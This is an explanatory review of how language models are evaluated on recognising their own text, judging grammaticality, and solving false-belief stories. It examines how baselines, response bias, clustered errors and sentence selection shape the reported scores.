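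Davidson and colleagues think the models were picking the answer they judged best. GPT-3.5 chose its own answer over one from Claude 3 Opus only about 30% of the time, while Opus chose its own over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time. The order of preference was roughly the same whichever model was choosing. It also hardly changed when Davidson and colleagues asked the models which answer they preferred, without mentioning authorship.

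The average score supports this explanation. If all the models chose only by a shared ranking of quality, their scores should average about 0.5, because whenever two models agree that the first one's answer is better, the first picks its own answer and the second doesn't. The ten scores average 0.505. Some models did well and others badly, but as a group they had almost no tendency to favour their own answers.

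A shared ranking can't fully explain the summary results. When Panickssery and colleagues asked which summary was better, the scores of any two models added up to more than 1, so each model must have favoured its own summaries to some extent. They suspect that recognition causes this favouritism, mainly because training a model to recognise its summaries also made it prefer them. But without this training, GPT-4 preferred its own summaries (0.705 and 0.912) more strongly than it identified them as its own. Its recognition score could be a by-product of that preference.

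### When nine texts in ten are someone else's

Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, tried to resolve the disagreement by testing ten newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, on topics such as remote work and renewable energy. In one task, each model had to judge whether it had generated a single text shown to it. In the other, it had to identify which of the ten models had generated the text.

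In the yes/no task, only a tenth of the texts are a model's own, so a respondent that always answered "no" would be right 90% of the time. No model beat that score. Mean accuracy was 82.1% for the shorter texts and 72.3% for the longer ones, and one model got only 11.4% of the longer texts right. The means would be impressive if the chance level were 50%, as it was when models chose between two texts.

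Let h be the share of its own texts that a model claims (its hit rate), and f the share of other texts that it claims (its false-alarm rate). Then

accuracy = 0.1 × h + 0.9 × (1 − f)

If a model's answers carry no information about authorship, h and f are equal, and a model that answers yes to a share y of the texts has an accuracy of 0.9 − 0.8y. Its accuracy then depends only on how often it answers yes. Answering yes to a random tenth of the texts gives 82%, almost exactly the mean for the shorter texts. Answering yes to about 98% of them gives 11.4%, and Gemini was the only model that mostly answered yes to the longer texts.

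A model can have some ability to recognise its own text and still score below 90% accuracy, which Bai and colleagues treat as a failure of self-recognition. By the formula, accuracy exceeds 90% only if h is more than nine times f. A model that claimed 60% of its own texts and 20% of the others would clearly have some ability, but its accuracy would be 78%. Because the baseline is 90%, a score of 82% is no evidence of recognition, but it doesn't rule out the ability.

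Balanced accuracy, which Hou and colleagues used for the 2-back task, is a better measure here. It equals (h + 1 − f)/2, which is 50% whenever h and f are equal.

| Respondent | Own texts claimed | Other texts claimed | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says no | 0% | 0% | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| Claims a tenth at random | 10% | 10% | 82% | 50% | 10% |
| Always says yes | 100% | 100% | 10% | 50% | 18% |
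| Has some ability, claims few texts | 60% | 20% | 78% | 70% | 35% |
| Has some ability, claims many texts | 90% | 50% | 54% | 70% | 28% |

The last column is the measure that Bai and colleagues report alongside accuracy. F1 combines precision, the share of a model's claims that are right, with recall, which is another name for the hit rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Always answering "no" gets an F1 of zero (by convention, as the model makes no claims), but F1 does reward claiming every text. A model that does so has a precision of 10% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of 18%, well above the 10% that Bai and colleagues take as random performance. They note that GLM-4.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini got their higher F1 scores by claiming a great many texts that they hadn't written.

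A model can also have a low F1 even if it has some ability to recognise its own text. The last two respondents in the table have the same balanced accuracy, but the one that claims more texts has a lower F1. All ten models had an F1 below 30%, which is compatible with a balanced accuracy of 70%. Each model's hit and false-alarm rates would be much more informative, and signal detection theory uses them to separate sensitivity from response bias.

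Bai and colleagues have better evidence of failure for the models that often claimed authorship, because these seem to have claimed texts regardless of who wrote them. But DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT-5 and Grok claimed almost nothing, so it is hard to tell from their answers what they could have recognised. In one case GPT-5 reasoned that it should lean towards "no" because it wasn't a good idea to claim authorship without certainty. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have trained commercial models to avoid such claims.

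### Ten answers about each text

The ten-way task has a simpler baseline. Each model wrote exactly 100 of the 1,000 texts, so random guessing and always naming the same model both give 10%. Bai and colleagues report overall accuracies of 10.3% and 10.9% for the two text lengths, but are inconsistent about which is which. Their introduction gives 10.3% for the 100-word texts, while their results section gives 10.9%. The introduction is probably right, because the appendix gives a larger p-value for the 100-word texts (0.75) than for the 500-word texts (0.34), and the score closer to 10% must have the larger p-value.

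If the 10,000 answers for each length were independent, the standard error under guessing would be the square root of 0.1 × 0.9/10,000, or 0.3 percentage points. A score of 10.9% would then be three standard errors above the 10% expected by chance, with a p-value of about 0.003. But Bai and colleagues report a 95% interval of 9.1% to 13.0% and conclude that the models did no better than chance.

That interval is the Wilson interval for 109 right answers out of 1,000, and the p-value of 0.34 also fits 1,000 answers. The intervals for the yes/no task are even wider, and match 82 and 72 right answers out of 100. Bai and colleagues describe a Wilson calculation with no adjustment for related answers, and don't explain why they used these smaller totals.

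Still, 10,000 would be the wrong number too, because ten models answered about each text. If a text sounds like GPT-4.1, several models will probably say so, and they will be right or wrong together. Statisticians call such a group of related answers a cluster. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which takes this into account:

SE(clustered)² = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of answers, sᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and s̄ is the mean of the sᵢ. The sum runs over every ordered pair of different answers in the same cluster. If answers in a cluster tend to be right or wrong together, the sum is positive and the clustered standard error is larger than the ordinary one. If every cluster has m answers and any two of them have correlation ρ, the clustered standard error is √(1 + (m − 1)ρ) times the ordinary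 one.

With ten answers per text, a correlation of 0.15 between answers about the same text is enough to bring 10.9% within 1.96 standard errors of chance. Perfect correlation would raise the standard error to 0.95 points, the same as for 1,000 independent answers.

Correlations above 0.15 occur in practice. Miller's example is MGSM, a test whose 2,500 questions are 250 school mathematics problems, each in several languages. Clustering made the standard error 1.88 times as large. With the same factor, 10.9% would be only 1.6 standard errors above chance. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the factor was about 3.

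Bai and colleagues may therefore be right that the models didn't beat chance, though their calculation doesn't establish it. Clustering by text isn't ideal here either. If all ten models always answered "GPT-4.1", their answers would be perfectly correlated, but they would always score exactly 10%, because the testers fixed the number of texts from each model. Shuffling the answer key, as for correlated prompts, while keeping the ten answers to each text together would be fairer. Even if the result passed this test, 10.9% accuracy would be of no practical use for identifying authors.

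### Guessing GPT or Claude

The ten-way answers follow a very strong pattern that has little to do with who wrote the text. Guesses named a GPT or Claude model 97.7% of the time for the 500-word texts and 94.0% for the 100-word texts, although the four GPT and Claude models wrote only 40% of the texts. Bai and colleagues report a chi-square statistic of 1,387 for this imbalance, where a value of about 4 would be significant. They calculated it as if there were only 1,000 guesses, so correlation between the models can't explain the result.

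Only five models ever named themselves as the author of a shorter text, and only four did so for a longer one. According to Bai and colleagues, GPT-4.1 named itself as the author of every text, so it would have been right about all 100 of its own texts and wrong about the other 900. Someone who tested GPT-4.1 only on its own texts would have reported perfect self-recognition.

The reasoning that some models wrote before answering suggests where the pattern comes from. They often ranked GPT, Claude and Gemini as top-tier models and attributed good writing to them, much as Davidson and colleagues' models picked the best answer. GPT-5 attributed one text to Claude because it contained a "not merely X but Y" construction, but the text was by Gemini, which used "not merely" more than any other model.

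Some of the failure may come from the names in the list. GPT-5 sometimes reasoned that "gpt-5" couldn't be the answer because no such model existed yet. Knowing one's product name is a separate demand from recognising one's writing, and Millière and Rathkopf would want to remove that demand before inferring that the ability is missing. But Bai and colleagues found that nine of the ten models could reliably name their own family (GLM called itself Claude half the time). They argue that this should be enough for models outside the GPT family to find their own names in the list. Telling the models in advance which ten models had written the texts also barely helped.

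### Signs of recognition in the output probabilities

A model that gives wrong answers about authorship may still process its own text differently from other models' text. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured this using the entropy of next-word predictions, which is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one word and high when it spreads the probability over many. Five models answered the same 20 prompts, and each then read all five sets of answers. Every model had lower average entropy on its own answers than on any other model's.

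The design rules out the possibility that one model's answers were simply more predictable than the rest, because all five models would then have had their lowest entropy on those answers. If each model's lowest entropy fell on one of the five sets at random, all five models would have it on their own answers about once in 3,000 times. The effect was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. It was absent in a version of Llama that had not been further trained to act as an assistant.

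These findings don't conflict with the failures in explicit answers, because a model can have lower entropy on its own text without using that difference when asked who wrote it. G. and Lindsey found some direct evidence of this. They wrote the first few words of Llama 3.1 70B's answer for it, then asked it whether someone had done so, which it could often tell. They could reverse its verdict by changing its internal representation of the user's question. The part of the change that corresponded to entropy and surprise had no effect on the verdict, while the rest reproduced the full effect. At least for this model and task, the explicit report relied on a mechanism other than entropy and surprise.

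Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Surgery*, also argue that models have an ability that their answers don't show. When three models with about 8 billion parameters judged one text at a time, their average accuracies were 39%, 49% and 49%, although their internal features differed between their own texts and others. A method that used these features raised the averages to between 66% and 88%. This is weak evidence that the models recognised anything, because the method itself identifies the author, using what it learned from labelled examples, and then edits the model's internal state so that the model gives that answer. *Strangers to Themselves* cites research in which separate classifiers identified a text's source model with high accuracy, so we would expect such features whether or not a model can recognise itself.

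*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) describes another test, in which style is useless as a cue. The test puts the same message into a conversation as the model's own turn, the user's turn or a system message, and checks whether the model recognises its own turns. The model may not have written the message in its turn, so the test measures whether it recognises a role in the conversation, not whether it recognises text it wrote.

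Models' explicit answers can also look very accurate against some comparison texts. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) found that Llama 3.1 70B claimed its own one-sentence summaries with a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88, and human-written ones with a probability near zero. That is a balanced accuracy of about 93% against human text. But the model claimed summaries by its base model (the version before assistant training) with a similar probability, so its balanced accuracy against those would be close to 50%. When it had been instructed to be a pirate, it later claimed the summaries it had written with a probability of only 0.05.

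Llama seems to have recognised the style of a typical AI assistant, which is a good guide to authorship only when the other texts are in a different style. This could explain part of the disagreement between the studies, because Panickssery et al. included human texts among the alternatives, while Davidson et al. and Bai et al. used only texts by AI assistants.

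## Grammaticality judgements: sensitivity and the habit of saying yes

Hit and false-alarm rates are also central to a dispute about whether language models can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The dispute began with *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2023), which tested two versions of GPT-3 (davinci2 and davinci3) and an early version of ChatGPT. The test used 80 English sentences, half of them ungrammatical, covering eight constructions such as the order of adjectives. Each model was asked "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" ten times per sentence, for a total of 800 answers per model.

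The three models were right 59.0%, 55.6% and 57.0% of the time, where always answering "yes" would have scored 50%. Their overall accuracy was significantly above chance (p = 0.009), but none of them beat 50% on the ungrammatical sentences. Across all sentences, they answered "yes" 60%, 89% and 75% of the time. Dentella and colleagues also tested 80 native English speakers, who each judged ten sentences for one construction, repeating each judgement ten times. The humans did about as well as the models on grammatical sentences and far better on ungrammatical ones. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models were insensitive to violations of grammar and biased towards "yes", and that this undermines claims that they have human-like language abilities.

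The bias is clear, but the insensitivity doesn't follow. Because half the sentences were grammatical, one can work out the hit rate H (the share of grammatical sentences a model accepted) and the false-alarm rate F (the share of ungrammatical ones it accepted) from the published figures:

H = accuracy + yes rate − 0.5

F = yes rate − accuracy + 0.5

The model davinci3 accepted about 95% of grammatical sentences (H) and about 84% of ungrammatical ones (F). It was wrong about most ungrammatical sentences, but it still accepted them less often than grammatical ones.

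### Separating sensitivity from response bias

Signal detection theory separates a respondent's ability to distinguish two kinds of item from its tendency to say yes. Psychologists use it, for example, to analyse memory tests in which people say whether they have seen an item before. The version in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) assumes that each item produces some amount of evidence, and that the respondent says yes when the evidence exceeds a threshold, called the criterion. In a grammaticality test, this would be evidence that a sentence is grammatical. The amount of evidence follows a bell-shaped curve for each kind of sentence, with a higher average for grammatical ones.

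Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, gives the standard formulas for d′ and for the criterion c:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

Here z(p) is the value that has a proportion p of the standard normal distribution below it. A negative c means the model tends to say yes.

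Suppose a model accepts 90% of grammatical sentences and 70% of ungrammatical ones. It judges 90% of the grammatical sentences and 30% of the ungrammatical ones correctly, so its accuracy on a balanced test is 60%. Since z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.7) is 0.52, d′ is about 0.76 and c is about −0.90.

With the same sensitivity but no bias, the model's criterion would lie halfway between the two averages, 0.38 standard deviations from each. The model would judge about 65% of the sentences correctly, which is the proportion of a standard normal distribution below 0.38.

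Now suppose the tester shows the model one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence and asks which is grammatical. The model picks the sentence with more evidence of being grammatical, so a bias towards saying yes doesn't affect its choice. The difference in evidence between the two sentences averages 0.76. Its standard deviation is √2, because the evidence for each sentence varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. The model therefore chooses correctly about 70% of the time, which is the proportion of a standard normal curve below 0.76/√2.

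A yes/no score of 60% and a paired score of 70% can therefore reflect the same sensitivity. Someone who saw only the scores might think the second model was better, or that the paired question had brought out hidden knowledge.

| Respondent | Hits | False alarms | Yes/no accuracy | d′ | Accuracy without bias | Accuracy on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 90% | 70% | 60% | 0.76 | 65% | 70% |
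| davinci2 | 69% | 51% | 59% | 0.47 | 59% | 63% |
| davinci3 | 95% | 84% | 56% | 0.64 | 63% | 68% |
| ChatGPT (2023) | 82% | 68% | 57% | 0.45 | 59% | 62% |

The last two columns are predictions. Of the three models, davinci3 had the lowest accuracy but the highest estimated sensitivity, though with only 80 sentences the difference could easily be due to chance. The table also shows that the habit of saying yes wasn't hiding much ability. Without it, davinci3 would still have been wrong on more than a third of the sentences.

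These predictions assume that the evidence varies as much among grammatical sentences as among ungrammatical ones. This equal-variance assumption matters a lot when a respondent is strongly biased. If the standard deviation were 1.5 times as large for ungrammatical sentences, the same 90% hits and 70% false alarms would imply only about 61% accuracy on pairs. A tester can't check the assumption from a single hit rate and false-alarm rate, because some criterion and d′ will fit any two rates. The tester would have to shift the criterion, for instance by changing the prompt, and see whether the estimate of d′ stays the same.

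*Represented but misread* (2026) did something similar with models that classified texts. Attempts to change the response bias mostly moved the criterion and left sensitivity roughly unchanged, so the theory seems to fit models reasonably well. The criterion depended on both the prompt and the model, which is a reason not to treat a yes-bias as a fixed trait.

A yes-bias can also raise a score. *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* includes a set of questions whose correct answers are disproportionately "yes", and many models scored higher because they favoured that answer. Newer models tended to favour it less and therefore scored lower.

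### Asking the same question ten times

Dentella and colleagues also tested whether the models gave the same answer each time they were asked about a sentence. They counted oscillations, which are changes from the previous answer about that sentence, and deviations, which are instances of the model's less frequent answer. A model that answers yes five times and then no five times has one oscillation and five deviations, while one that alternates between yes and no for ten answers has nine oscillations and also five deviations.

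The models averaged 1.84 deviations in ten answers. If each had said yes at random at its own overall rate, whatever the sentence, the average would have been about 2.4. The answers therefore depended somewhat on the sentence, but not necessarily on its grammar. Stability isn't evidence of knowledge, since a model that always says yes is perfectly stable. Dentella and colleagues think a tendency to say yes is probably why davinci3 was the steadiest of the three.

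To check whether the instability explained the low accuracy, they then kept only each model's more frequent answer to each sentence. The share of yes answers rose from 75% to 85%, and accuracy rose on grammatical sentences but fell on ungrammatical ones, as one would expect from a respondent biased towards yes.

Suppose the model in the worked example has a 90% chance of accepting any grammatical sentence each time the tester asks, and a 70% chance of accepting any ungrammatical one. A majority vote over ten answers would accept nearly all the grammatical sentences but also most of the ungrammatical ones, and accuracy would fall from 60% to about 55%. But a majority vote discards useful information in the repeated answers. If the tester instead counted a sentence as accepted only when the model said yes at least nine times, accuracy would rise to 79%.

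If the model instead always accepted the same 70% of ungrammatical sentences, repeating the questions would add no information, and no counting rule would help. Instability therefore helps us interpret the 60%, because it shows whether the mistakes are scattered across attempts or tied to particular sentences. The three models fell somewhere between these two cases. Some of their instability may have come from the default settings Dentella and colleagues used, which let a model choose its words partly at random.

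### Probabilities of matched sentences

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, objected that the yes/no question also tests whether a model knows what "grammatically correct" means. People can speak a language well without being able to explain its rules. So they measured the probabilities that davinci2 and davinci3 assigned to the sentences themselves. For each sentence, they wrote a counterpart that differed only in the grammatical feature at issue, then counted how often the grammatical version was more probable.

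The models scored at or near 100% on seven of the eight constructions. The exception was sentences with a clause embedded in the middle, on which humans also did badly. The less probable a sentence was under a model, relative to its counterpart, the fewer people accepted it, with correlations between improbability and acceptance of −0.74 for davinci2 and −0.67 for davinci3.

Hu and colleagues also questioned the answer key. It counts "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43% of people accepted sentences of that type. It also marks singular "themselves" as wrong, though many speakers use it. Some of the mistakes attributed to humans or models may therefore be differences in usage.

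Finally, they pointed out that the humans pressed one of two keys, C for correct or N for not correct, while the models answered freely. When Hu and colleagues gave models the human instructions, the yes-bias disappeared in davinci3 but not in davinci2. Both still scored near chance, which fits the estimate that davinci3's bias was hiding very little sensitivity. Two newer models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, had no yes-bias and did better than the humans.

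An earlier paper, *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023), compared the two methods more systematically, testing six models on 735 matched pairs of sentences. Comparing probabilities nearly always worked at least as well as asking the model. Models that beat chance also answered more accurately when the prompt showed both sentences than when it showed one. Signal detection theory predicts some of that gain even if sensitivity is unchanged.

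Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a question about grammar isn't conclusive evidence that the model lacks grammatical knowledge. They suggest treating the string probabilities as the model's competence and its stated answers as performance. This fits Millière and Rathkopf's distinction, with the explicit question as the additional demand.

### The reply in Biolinguistics

Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024) accused Hu and colleagues of a double standard in *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans*. People in the original study had judged single sentences without needing a matched version for comparison. They argued that a sentence either breaks a rule or doesn't, so if probability reflects grammaticality, some cut-off should separate the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones.

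Leivada and colleagues looked for the best cut-off in the probabilities that Hu and colleagues had published. It classified only 60% of sentences correctly for davinci2 and 58% for davinci3, almost the same accuracy as the models' stated answers. Across 13 other models and two sets of sentences, the best cut-offs classified 55% to 61% correctly. These figures are, if anything, too high, because Leivada and colleagues chose and scored each cut-off on the same sentences.

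Leivada and colleagues also found problems in the rerun with the human instructions. One model replied "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", which Hu and colleagues counted as a correct "C". When Leivada and colleagues marked such replies as wrong, humans were again more accurate than davinci2 and davinci3. GPT-4 did better, but the sentences had already been online for some time and could have influenced its training.

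The change of format explains only a small part of why the same probabilities give nearly 100% accuracy on pairs but 60% on single sentences. An unbiased accuracy of 60% on single sentences corresponds to a d′ of about 0.51, which would give 64% on pairs of unrelated sentences.

Most of the difference comes from matching the sentences. A long sentence full of rare words is improbable whether or not it is grammatical, and so is its counterpart. If the evidence for the two sentences has correlation ρ, their shared variation cancels when one compares them, and the expected accuracy on pairs is

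Φ(d′ / √(2 × (1 − ρ)))

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal curve below x. With a d′ of 0.51 and a correlation of 0.95, this is about 95%. Both sides' numbers can therefore be right, and the disagreement is about which comparison is relevant.

### What makes a sentence probable

Hu and several colleagues have since developed this answer into a theory. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, suppose that a writer starts with a message m and usually expresses it grammatically (g = 1) but occasionally makes an error (g = 0). The probability of a string s is then a sum over the possible messages and both values of g:

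P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

The log probability of a grammatical sentence, log P(s), is approximately that of its message, log P(m). For a version with one error, it is approximately log P(m) + log ε plus a constant, where ε is the small probability of an error. Subtracting one from the other cancels log P(m) and leaves the effect of the error. The message terms don't cancel when the sentences are unrelated, so a likely message can outweigh an error. For example, GPT-2 assigns a higher probability to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" than to the grammatical "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons.

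The theory predicts that probability will separate unmatched sentences poorly, as the critics had found. Hu and colleagues tested its predictions on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. In English, GPT-2 and Llama 3 70B preferred the grammatical sentence in about 80% of matched pairs. For unmatched sentences, Hu and colleagues used AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. It never exceeded 0.75, even after they adjusted the probabilities for length and word frequency. Both measures compare two sentences and have a chance level of 50%, so the paired format can't explain the higher score on matched pairs.

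This answers the demand for a single cut-off well. It is less clear that the preference for grammatical sentences reflects rules of grammar, since a model might prefer them only because they resemble more of its training text. Leivada and colleagues raised this possibility in 2024, and a larger group followed it up.

Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, compared 50 ordinary sentences with altered versions. "John was craving a glass of cold water" became ungrammatical with "water cold", odd in context with "cold tears", and nonsensical with "cold laptops". In seven of the eight models they tested, the ungrammatical versions were about as surprising as the odd ones, and in the eighth they were less surprising. In all eight, the nonsensical versions were more surprising than the ungrammatical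 ones.

A sentence therefore isn't necessarily ungrammatical because a model assigns it a low probability. But "cold laptops" changes the message as well as its probability, so Hu and colleagues' theory would predict a large drop there too. The experiment shows that pairs differing only in grammar need controls, since their designer has already ruled out every other source of surprise, but it doesn't refute their use. A pair whose ungrammatical version contains the more common word sequence would be a better test than "water cold", which is both ungrammatical and rare.

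The two methods support different claims. A high score on matched pairs is evidence that a model's predictions are sensitive to the difference between a correct sentence and a faulty version of it, while a high score on stated answers is evidence that the model can classify a sentence when asked. A linguist who wants to know what can be learned from text alone may care mostly about the probabilities. Someone who wants a grammar checker needs accurate stated answers, because a low probability for a mistake is of little use to them if the model still calls the sentence correct.

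### Sentences chosen to fool models

The models in the original dispute are now very old, but newer models' stated judgements can still look poor on a hard enough test. In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) tested 53 models on 100 sentences in each of 30 languages. Half the sentences contained an error. The prompt asked whether there were "any grammar or spelling issues", so this time "yes" meant the sentence was wrong.

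Burkert and colleagues score the answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect answers, 0 for chance and −1 if every answer is wrong. On a balanced test, with H now the share of faulty sentences that the model flags, F the share of correct ones it flags, and q the share of all sentences it flags, the coefficient is

(H − F) / (2 × √(q × (1 − q)))

Even at their best settings, 29 of the 53 models scored at or below chance. The best score was only 0.36, or about 68% right answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 were the only models above 0.3. They flagged more sentences than the average model but also did better than average on the correct sentences, so a change of criterion alone doesn't explain their results.

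Across all models, only 45% of answers reported an error, although half the sentences had one. This suggests a mild tendency to accept sentences, regardless of which word expresses acceptance. The choice of sentences could have distorted that figure, but the experience of the linguists who wrote them offers some independent support. In most languages, they found it harder to write correct sentences that models would wrongly flag than incorrect ones that models would wrongly accept. Native speakers often make many of these errors, so models have probably seen them many times in ordinary text.

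Burkert and colleagues say that their test measures stated judgements and may underestimate what the models have learned. They also warn that using probabilities has its own problems. In a preliminary experiment by Hu and Levy on Mandarin, models chose the better of two sentences about 80% of the time when asked, but only about 60% of the time when their choice was inferred from the probabilities they assigned to the sentences.

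The more important limit is how Burkert and colleagues chose the sentences. At least two of the five models on a fixed panel had to misjudge each sentence, and the team then kept the sentences that the most models misjudged. Two other linguists checked every sentence, so the answer key should be fairly reliable, but choosing sentences this way still lowers the scores a great deal.

A simplified example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose five models each misjudge 10% of sentences, independently of each other. About 8% of sentences will be misjudged by at least two models. On those sentences, each model is wrong 42% of the time, so its accuracy drops from 90% to 58%. If the tester keeps only sentences that at least three models misjudge, accuracy drops to 39%, well below chance, even though the models' knowledge of grammar hasn't changed.

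A new model whose mistakes were unrelated to the panel's would still score 90% on the selected sentences. But models learn from similar text and tend to make similar mistakes, so the selection can also lower the scores of models outside the panel. Qwen 3-235B had the lowest score, −0.34, and it wasn't on the panel or made by any company whose models were.

Burkert and colleagues checked this by testing models on other sentences that the linguists had written and validated, without selecting the hardest. Scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.94. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.94, compared with 0.36 on the hardest sentences, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.90, compared with 0.18. The near-chance results are good evidence that models share blind spots in many languages, and could help developers find them. But we can infer very little from those results about how often a model would miss a mistake in an ordinary email.

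## False-belief stories: one task scored by different criteria

A capable model can score low because the test uses hard sentences, or because a strict scoring rule counts a task as solved only if the model answers every question in a related set correctly. Such a rule greatly changed the results of a well-known study of theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what others know, believe and want.

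Psychologists often test theory of mind in children with false-belief stories. Kosinski (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, gave language models a story in which John puts a cat in a basket, closes it and goes to school. While John is away, Mark moves the cat to a box. When John comes home and wants to play with the cat, he will look in the basket, because he doesn't know that the cat has moved. A respondent that considers only where the cat actually is will say the box. In another common kind of story, a character reads a misleading label, such as "chocolate" on a closed bag of popcorn, and the respondent has to say what the character believes is inside.

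A model that answers "basket" may have worked out what John knows, but it may also have guessed, or named the first place John put the cat.

### Sixteen prompts for one task

Kosinski's study used 40 newly written tasks, 20 of each kind, because models had probably seen the classic stories in training. Each task has eight scenarios. Four are the false-belief story and three true-belief controls, which change the story slightly so that the character ends up with a correct belief. The other four are reversed versions of these, with the two places (or the label and the contents) swapped.

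| What happens | Where John will look | Model that always names the original location | Model that always names the actual location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark moves the cat while John is away | Basket | Right | Wrong |
| John watches Mark move the cat | Box | Wrong | Right |
| Mark moves the cat and phones John to tell him | Box | Wrong | Right |
| Mark takes the cat out, then puts it back | Basket | Right | Right |

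A model that tracks John's knowledge and one that always names the cat's original location give the same answer to the false-belief story. Their answers differ in the second and third scenarios, where the cat still moves but John knows about it. The reversed versions detect a model that is merely biased toward the word "basket".

Each scenario comes with two prompts, one about where the cat is and one about where John will look. Kosinski counted a task as solved only if the model answered all 16 prompts correctly. A model that ignores beliefs and always names the cat's actual location would solve no tasks by this criterion, but its average accuracy would be 87.5%, because it would get all eight location prompts and six of the eight belief prompts right.

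If a model has the same probability p of answering each prompt correctly, and its answers are independent, it solves a task with probability p^16. A model that is right 50% of the time solves one task in 65,536. At 90% accuracy per prompt, it solves about 19% of tasks, at 95% it solves 44%, and at 99% it solves 85%.

GPT-3-davinci-003 (November 2022) and ChatGPT-3.5-turbo (March 2023) each solved 20% of the tasks, while GPT-4 (June 2023) solved 75%. Under the same assumptions, these scores imply per-prompt accuracies of about 90% and 98%, so the gap is 55 percentage points when measured by task but only about 8 when measured by prompt.

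The assumptions are certainly false, though. Mistakes probably cluster, since a model that misunderstands a story will tend to get several prompts about it wrong. A model with an average accuracy of 90% could solve 90% of the tasks, if all its mistakes fall in the other tenth, or none, if it makes at least one mistake in every task. The prompts also differ in difficulty. A model that always gets the cat's location right but has a 50% chance of getting John's belief right on each prompt would solve, on average, one task in 256.

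The first preprint of the study, from February 2023, had no true-belief controls, and models did far better. GPT-3-davinci-003 solved 90% of the original tasks. It solved 60% after Kosinski revised the stories at the reviewers' request, and 20% once solving a task also required passing the controls. GPT-4 fell only from 95% to 75% over the same changes, which Kosinski takes as a sign of robustness.

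Davinci-003's score could have fallen from 60% to 20% just because the controls raised the number of prompts per task from four to 16, so the fall doesn't show that the model had mostly been assuming that characters are always wrong. If it solved 60% of the four-prompt tasks, and the other twelve prompts were just as hard and independent, we would expect it to solve 0.6 to the power 4, or 13%, of the full tasks, which is slightly less than it did. A model that always assumed the character was wrong would have solved none. Separate scores for each control would be much more informative than the total.

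The study's error bars are also too narrow. Its 95% interval for GPT-4, from 66% to 84%, matches the normal approximation for 80 tasks, but there were only 40. The Wilson interval for 30 out of 40 runs from 60% to 86%. The study also reports that GPT-4 did better on the label stories than on the transfer stories (90% against 60%, p = 0.01). With 20 tasks of each kind, the same test gives a p-value of about 0.07.

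Kosinski describes GPT-4 as performing on par with six-year-old children. The figures for children come from a review of 178 earlier studies, and Kosinski notes that studies of people usually score answers less strictly. The comparison is therefore somewhat unfair to the models, and we can infer little from it about how a six-year-old would do on 16 prompts per task.

### Ullman's altered stories

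Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, responded to the first preprint by changing two of its stories in eight ways and giving them to the same GPT-3.5 model. The changes should have made the right answer obvious, but the model kept giving the answer to the original story:

| Change to the story | Wrong answer | Probability of the wrong answer |
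|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam believes it contains chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read the label | Sam believes it contains chocolate | 98% |
| A friend she trusts has told Sam about the popcorn | Sam believes it contains chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Sam believes it contains chocolate | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 94% |
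| The cat sits on the containers, in plain view | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark thinks the cat is where John left it | 99% |

Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than a high average. Suppose a machine answers 100 problems like 3 × 7 correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261. Nobody should credit it with 99% success at multiplication, because the failure suggests that it memorised answers instead of learning a general method.

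In reply, Kosinski points out that eight examples based on two of the 40 tasks aren't enough to estimate how often the model fails, and that no number of failures can prove that an ability is absent. Failures can also have causes unrelated to the ability being tested. Children have failed an intelligence-test question because they didn't know what a regatta was, and a model might likewise fail the transparent-bag story because it doesn't understand transparency.

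The point about failure rates is correct, but it doesn't fully answer Ullman, who was disputing that the model had a general ability. A claim like "can infer what people believe" clearly covers the altered stories. The point about transparency applies to only some of the stories, because the model also failed when asked about Mark, a question that involves no new physical concept. Kosinski's revised study does include a control in which someone tells the character the truth, which is much like two of Ullman's changes.

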